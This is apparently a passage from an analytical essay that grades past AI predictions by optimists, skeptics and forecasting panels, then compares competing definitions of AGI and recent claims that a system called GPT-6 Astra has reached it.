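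Other optimists did worse in 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded twelve predictions about that year. She judged one correct, one partly correct, and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another of the nine was a forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward. That forecast had a Brier score of 0.36. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction, which underestimated language models.

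One of Taylor's verdicts shows how much can depend on a forecast's wording. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months. He didn't say whose code or how to measure it. Taylor marked the prediction false "in the relevant sense", because she doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure. According to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, put the share of the company's merged code that Claude wrote in May at over 80%. That figure falls short of Amodei's forecast, eight months after his deadline.

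These lists are biased against optimists. As Taylor says, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Someone who thinks next year will be much like this one rarely says so in public. The bias is stronger in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which records the "loudest" public predictions. Only one of the five it has settled came true, but that is weak evidence of how well a typical AI researcher forecasts.

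### Skeptics, from Dreyfus to Marcus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI when its reputation was high, in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Researchers at the time mostly tried to build intelligence from symbols and explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that people mostly don't think this way. A person walking into a restaurant knows many things about chairs, waiters and money without consulting a list of facts, and a program given such a list would need further rules to decide which facts matter. He expected rule-based programs to do well in small, artificial settings and fail in ordinary life.

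Dreyfus was largely right about that. Expert systems broke down in this way, and decades of encoding common sense by hand never produced a program that had it. But he rarely gave dates, so most of his case can't be scored as a forecast. His explanation of why one approach would fail has held up better than most predictions of the period.

Dreyfus's critics preferred to talk about chess. He wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs that existed in 1965 and had never said that computers couldn't learn to play well. He had a point about the wording, but he had also argued that strong players notice promising moves without counting through the alternatives, and that programs couldn't get far by counting. He understood how people play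 chess, but machines turned out not to need to play that way. Deep Blue, the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match, examined about 200 million positions a second.

In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought neural networks were more likely to succeed than rule-based programs, but doubted that a network could generalize as people do unless it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. Language models have neither, yet they handle everyday language far better than this argument suggests.

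In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, but in 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him in every game of a four-game match. His skeptical forecast was correct only because he limited it to ten years.

Rodney Brooks, a skeptic who helped found the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight on January 1, 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

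In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the latest edition, from mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates and left 19 open. In six of the seven, he had predicted that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028. One was about a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. Brooks says nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks. Another was about a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, and he has seen no plausible demonstration of that either. In the seventh, he had predicted that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. They aren't, and he concedes that he was too optimistic.

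Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Someone can do well at these just by naming late dates, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event comes in 2028 or never. Brooks's position was still bold in 2018, when many companies were promising much earlier dates. But these predictions can fail only if he was too pessimistic. His predictions that something would happen by a given year were riskier, and several of them are misses or likely misses.

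Brooks also decides what counts. He predicted that no driverless taxi would serve arbitrary destinations in a major American city before 2032, and he still lists that prediction as open, though Waymo's passengers already choose their own destinations within its service areas. He argues that the cars aren't driverless in the sense people meant in 2018, because remote staff step in when they get stuck. That fairly describes what companies promised, but a grader who required only an empty driver's seat would mark the prediction wrong.

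In 2018, Brooks expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that remembers long-term context and doesn't fall into repetitive patterns. He counts this as too optimistic because language models have no proper memory of past events. But ChatGPT has been able to store details from earlier conversations since 2024, so an outside grader could reasonably count the prediction as correct.

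Brooks's most interesting success was partly luck, as he admits. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the key papers already existed. Language models became that thing in 2023, and the central paper behind them had appeared in June 2017. Brooks says he "had no idea it would be LLMs". His scorecard gave readers a good idea of how slowly robots would improve, but no warning of ChatGPT's abilities.

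Gary Marcus, a skeptic, and Miles Brundage, an optimist, have bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can perform eight of ten tasks by the deadline. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%. Marcus warns readers not to infer his own confidence from the odds.

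Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or quickly learning a new video game. Two need expert skill, and four would stretch the most talented people. The tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting published proofs into a form a computer can check. Three harder tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, each with little or no human help. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. A system may be partly tailored to a task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten separate systems would not qualify.

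These terms favor Marcus more than they first appear to. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks, and only seven fall outside the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel group, so he can't win unless AI achieves at least one of those three. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Forecasters on the site also gave AI a 90% chance of managing the proof task before 2030.

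The bet has about a year to run, and Marcus is ahead. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor marked that correct, but allowed that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. By Marcus's count, AI had still solved none of the tasks when Astra launched, but the judges haven't ruled on any of them. Marcus also says in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. That is his own count, and his summary of the year mixes checkable facts with judgments, such as that the economics of AI "look dubious".

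Skeptics who bet money have done badly. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) describe a wager in which Remmelt wins $25,000 if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026 and loses $5,000 if it doesn't. A crash requires at least two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter. Those thresholds now look very far away. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, as Fortune reported in August, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $20 billion by the end of 2025. But Remmelt needed only a one-in-six chance of a crash to justify the bet, so losing it wouldn't prove that he was unreasonable.

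### What panels expected

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked beyond the famous predictions, using a collection of 257 statements about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. People still cite the study as proof that AI experts have no special knowledge of when human-level AI will arrive.

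The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, found that the published data did not sort people into those two groups. She traced the finding to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The clustering at around 20 years doesn't depend on that error, but it shows only that many people predicted human-level AI a similar number of years away. Since human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, only forecasts that were too early could be proven wrong at the time of the study.

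Asking a panel in advance avoids most of these problems, because the organizers fix the questions and keep every answer. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to run a contest with $30,000 in prizes. Forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on one of these benchmarks, MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions.

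The forecasters expected 12.7% for June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. Google had trained Minerva on a large collection of scientific and mathematical text, and the model answered each problem many times and chose the most common answer. The forecast for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was also too low, though by much less. The forecast for recognizing actions in short videos was close. AI did worse than the forecasters expected on the last benchmark, which measured whether systems could recognize images that an adversary had subtly altered.

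The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, covered a wider range of questions. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions, and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They forecast alone and then in teams, with prizes for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

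In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points out of 42, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as its one success among settled forecasts. The Brier scores for the question are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible score of 1. A single miss could have been chance, but the same panel also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters missed by more than the experts did, although they have the better general record.

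The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public and asks them new questions every few weeks. Its 2026 results show a similar underestimate on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming competition problems. When researchers introduced the benchmark in 2025, no model could solve any of its hard problems on the first attempt. The median forecast was that AI systems would solve 14% of the hard problems, and they solved 33%. The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

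| Panel | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt's contest | Recognizing actions in video, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest | Recognizing altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
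| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | 33% |

Benchmark designers have also underestimated AI. Before launching ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even on games the systems could solve. Within six months, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels when running in the more favorable of two harnesses.

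### Too high for deployment, too low for tests?

People seem to expect too much of AI in the workplace and too little of it on tests, and one bet included examples of both. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slower AI progress than many of their peers did, offered even odds in 2022 that no more than one of seven things would happen before 2026. The seven included several test results, such as a score above 90% on MATH and a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, as well as a robot that could wash dishes and put them away reliably at close to human speed. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early, because the test results were coming so fast. The dishwashing robot still hadn't arrived when the deadline passed.

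But the forecasts that were too high and the ones that were too low mostly came from different people. The overoptimistic forecasts about jobs came from Simon, Hinton, Amodei and others who were building the technology, several of whom had a commercial interest in it. The forecasts that were too low on tests came from panels that included many people with no stake in AI. Promoters might overestimate everything and neutral forecasters might underestimate everything, in which case the pattern would reflect who made the forecasts rather than a difference between tests and workplaces.

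Promoters also overestimate test scores. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. One forecaster whom Taylor graded expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%.

Forecasts from the same people on both kinds of question are more informative. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked more than 400 people to forecast the following year. Their forecasts were fairly close on most benchmarks and sometimes a little high. They were much further off on revenue. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $16 billion, and it reached about $30 billion. This is the opposite of what the pattern predicts, at least if revenue counts as deployment.

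Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but they may not be using it to replace workers. A hospital can buy scan-reading software while hiring more radiologists. Forecasts have been too optimistic about AI replacing whole occupations and about robots working unsupervised in messy places. Forecasting panels have underestimated progress in mathematics and competitive programming, where software can often check answers automatically and developers can train a system on its own successes. On other tests, forecasts have missed in both directions, and recent revenue forecasts have been too low.

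The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should allow a better test, because it asks the same people about both. In the forecasts Taylor collected, its experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 2%. If the pattern holds, 18% will prove too high, even though the panel's forecasts on programming problems have been too low. If 18% also proves too low, the simplest explanation will be that these experts underestimate AI in general.

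## Is AGI too poorly defined to forecast or plan for?

The term "AGI" is too vague to forecast without a definition. Several have been proposed, but they differ so much that a system can meet one and fail another, and the expected dates are decades apart. The vagueness matters less for planning, because most plans depend on particular things an AI system might do, whether or not it counts as AGI.

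### Five definitions

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, but almost nobody noticed. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a group of researchers came up with it again a few years later when they needed a book title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it after the group had turned down "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". They wanted to distinguish their goal from programs that did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and they didn't need an exact definition to do that.

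Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical one in 2007. They treated intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment in which it can earn rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and simpler ones get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

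Nobody can calculate this score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also objects that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and that a suitable choice of language can make any agent score as optimal. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI, so even exact scores would rank agents without showing which were AGI.

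OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that a system must both be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing every step. OpenAI didn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls and it makes up less of what counts as economically valuable, so the threshold for AGI also moves.

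OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a firmer definition of AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights to the technology were to end when OpenAI reached it. At the end of 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that, but profit doesn't measure intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. A brilliant system would also fail the test if the lab that built it gave it away.

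In October 2025 the two companies, which had earlier tried using a profit figure, agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to Huxiu, they have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term. Both companies were well advised and had billions of dollars at stake, so this is the best evidence I know of that AGI is a bad thing to write into a contract.

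In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed defining AGI with a scale rather than a single threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists its six levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. In the version of the scale that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso system the 99th. Each level has a narrow and a general form. AlphaFold counts as Superhuman narrow AI, and the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging general AI.

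The scale lets people say how capable and how general a system is without arguing over the word "AGI". But assigning a percentile requires a list of tasks and a comparison group of people, and Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to later work. A follow-up from Google, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, and reports that a lack of empirical grounding still makes progress hard to communicate.

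| Definition | What counts as AGI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | No threshold; intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments | Nobody can compute the score |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | "Most" and "humans" are open to interpretation |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, as reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Profit doesn't measure intelligence |
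| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | For most earlier uses of the term, "Competent AGI": the median skilled adult's level on a wide range of non-physical tasks | No agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | The cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | The weights are a matter of choice |

### Scoring a language model like a person

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest toward an operational definition, one that specifies what observations would settle whether a system is AGI. They took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which sorts mental abilities into broad groups according to how people's scores on different tests vary together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

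| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
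| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got both points for deduction, two of the four for induction, both points for working out what other people believe, and the single point for planning. It got nothing for adapting to an unstated rule, for a total of 7. In memory retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

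GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, a model would reach 100 in early 2029, but little evidence supports this extrapolation. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points, and GPT-5 already has the maximum score in mathematics. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so their scores provide no basis for estimating when a model will reach the full 10 points there.

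Adding up the domains also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, the lowest scores pull the result down more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, whose earlier total was 58%.

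The stricter score is also partly arbitrary. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any domain scores zero. Fourati therefore replaces zero with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. Using a number a thousand times larger, still negligible as a measure of ability, would roughly double that score. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, but percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the underlying point, writing that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

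It is harder to decide whether tools should count as part of a model's abilities. A model with no lasting memory can keep notes in a file or reread a long record of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. A company selling the model could answer that people keep notebooks too, and that customers buy the whole system. The choice could change a model's score by up to 10 points in memory storage alone, and no experiment can settle it because it is a decision about what to measure.

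Another problem is that psychologists designed these tests to tell people apart, so the tests may barely cover abilities that nearly all adults share, such as noticing that a job has gone wrong and asking for help. The standard is also higher than its name suggests, because a score of 100 requires mastery of every domain, and many well-educated adults would fall short of that.

Still, the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues is a partial answer to Hanna and Bender's complaint that AGI means whatever suits the people building it. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus along with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who both take the prospect of dangerous AGI seriously. So critics and believers did adopt one definition in advance, but they haven't yet used it to reach a shared verdict on a current system. In August 2026 the paper's project page still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

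### What the definition does to the date

The clearest evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites these figures as a sign of how unsettled the field is.

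Those dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups of researchers to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and it assigned the questions at random, so neither adoption nor differences between the groups can explain the 69-year gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. Both definitions were fairly clear, but the answers still depended heavily on the phrasing, so a good definition makes a forecast checkable but not necessarily reliable.

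Metaculus defines AGI with lists of tests. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a version of the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The question on the "first general AI system" requires a longer and more adversarial Turing test, high scores on exam and programming questions, and the ability to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

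These lists show how an operational definition can go wrong. To qualify as weakly general, a system must have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. Developers now train models on much of the public internet, so a model could be far better at mathematics than the question demands and still not qualify. The other date, October 2032, depends partly on progress in robotics because the system must also assemble a model car.

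The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher bar, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

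| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests of language, common sense, mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
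| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

The condition in the institute's forecast is easy to overlook, but it changes the forecast date. An expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all. The expert's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the date by which they give AGI an even chance is later than 2050.

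Different people answered these surveys in different years, so differing definitions don't explain the whole spread in dates. But someone could consistently accept both Metaculus dates and the institute's, because the three dates are for different events that newspapers all call AGI.

### Objections to the concept itself

Some critics think better definitions wouldn't address the main problem. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they say the term makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers use the same word and assume they share a goal. Vagueness also makes bad science harder to detect, because a team that presents a result as a step toward AGI hasn't specified what result would have counted against that claim. And a definition that sounds technical may contain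 a value judgment. For example, a definition based on economically valuable work leaves out unpaid family care.

Two more traps concern how researchers choose goals. In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal with little merit of its own because of money or luck. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "generality" can mean in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to whether the system has seen the data before. The last trap they describe is excluding people and disciplines from setting the field's goals. They recommend pursuing a larger number of specific goals and involving more kinds of people in choosing them.

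Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case that these problems exist. The evidence that talk of AGI makes the problems worse is thinner, since researchers were chasing top scores on image-recognition benchmarks when few mentioned AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also grant that disputed terms such as privacy and fairness can be valuable. I find their argument persuasive about what to aim for, but much less so about what to expect, because companies can still reach a badly chosen goal.

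The philosopher Shannon Vallor goes further. In a post that 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes, she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning released. If she is right, general intelligence doesn't exist, and it makes no sense to ask when machines will have it. The blog replies that AGI is an economic term. On that reading, the question is what work machines will be able to do, and that has an answer whether or not general intelligence is a real property.

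Aguilera Briones predicts that the argument won't end, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1956 account of "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts and still disagree over whether it is a democracy, because they can reasonably give those features different weight. They keep arguing because calling a country a democracy praises it. Gallie also held that the meaning of such a concept can shift as circumstances change, and that each side knows others dispute its usage. He added that the rivals should all trace the concept back to an example they accept, and that their competition should help keep alive what that example achieved.

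Aguilera Briones says that "intelligence" meets several of these conditions, but leaves open whether it meets the one about a shared example. The paper then takes the claim that present systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checks it against the main families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Under the others, it was either false or had no yes-or-no answer. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

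I think Gallie's idea only partly fits AGI. One test is to ban the word and see what is left of the argument. Without the word "AGI", Marcus and Brockman could still disagree about how many of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet Astra's successors will manage, and events would settle that. Much of the rest of their disagreement would disappear. People arguing about democracy would still disagree without the word, because they want different things from a government. AGI is therefore mostly an ambiguous term, but it becomes a contested one where the label itself brings a reward, such as investment or a contractual right.

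In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor raise an objection that applies however AGI is defined. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test, which was unmistakable and mattered immediately. If people define AGI by what a system can do, they argue, reaching it will have no immediate consequences, because new technology takes years to spread. If people define it by its effects on the world, nobody can recognize it until those effects have happened, which is too late for a warning. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American, Altman similarly said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

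The best counterexample would be an AI system that could do AI research by itself. A lab could use it within days, without waiting for customers or regulators, and progress might then speed up sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, but even if they are wrong, the milestone would be automated research rather than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give that capability a separate name, "Recursive AI", and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could come before or after AGI.

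### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with the computer scientists Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability but not perfection, and it would be unfair to demand that a machine be good at everything when no human is. Part of their evidence was the Turing test. In an experiment published in 2025, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time, and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character.

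Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* that Chen's group had redefined the term. They traced the older meaning to Legg and Hutter, and said that some recent writers had replaced it with success on benchmarks or economic output. They also argued that similar behavior can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators often agreed about how reliable news sources were. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still answered confidently.

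The historical charge is only partly right. Gubrud's 1997 definition already required a system to be usable in industrial or military operations wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed, so economic definitions are not a recent corruption. Legg and Hutter's formula supports the demand for breadth but not the argument about internal processes, because it scores an agent only by the rewards it earns, regardless of how the agent works.

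How a system works matters to a forecaster if it helps predict where the system will fail, which is why the news study is useful. A model that is confident on weak evidence will do badly in jobs where the evidence is often weak, even if it matches people elsewhere. An employer would have little reason to care that a system reached its answers differently from people if it kept getting them right on every new task.

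Veteran researchers disagree in the same way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and he and Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that it had arrived. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power than today's models. Ben Goertzel, another founder, uses Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Agüera y Arcas is describing breadth, Bach efficiency and Goertzel creativity, so all three could be right.

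OpenAI made new claims about AGI at the Astra launch but did not define the term. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account of the press briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. This is hard to dispute, because no observation could disprove a claim that a spiritual concept had arrived.

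Astra could have been tested against the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter, which calls for comparing a system with workers across the economy. The scores that Business Standard reports don't measure this. Astra scored 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps, which suggests that it is useful for a good deal of office work but often fails at it.

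Outside assessments of Astra also differ. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that two analysts at the research firm Forrester classed it as an early form of "competent AGI", on the grounds that it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They conceded that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. The AGI Society reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it doesn't show AGI. Forrester's label resembles DeepMind's "Competent" level, but Forrester used its own criteria.

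Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced after the launch that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition and no further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), and Marcus complained that such declarations muddy the debate. Huang had been more careful in March 2024, when he said that AI might pass every human test within five years, but that AGI in the sense of thinking like a person could be much further off because scientists don't agree on how minds work. Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI, and Huang risks nothing by saying AGI has arrived without defining it.

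### Can a vague word still be useful?

People draw opposite conclusions from the argument over Astra. An essay in Huxiu argued that AGI isn't here, because the dispute would be over if AI had really crossed the threshold. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that ambiguity about a destination grows as one nears it. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post from January 2025, makes the same point using the example of a trip to New York. Travelers who live far away easily agree that they need to fly there, but they don't have to ask what each of them meant by a holiday in New York until the trip gets close.

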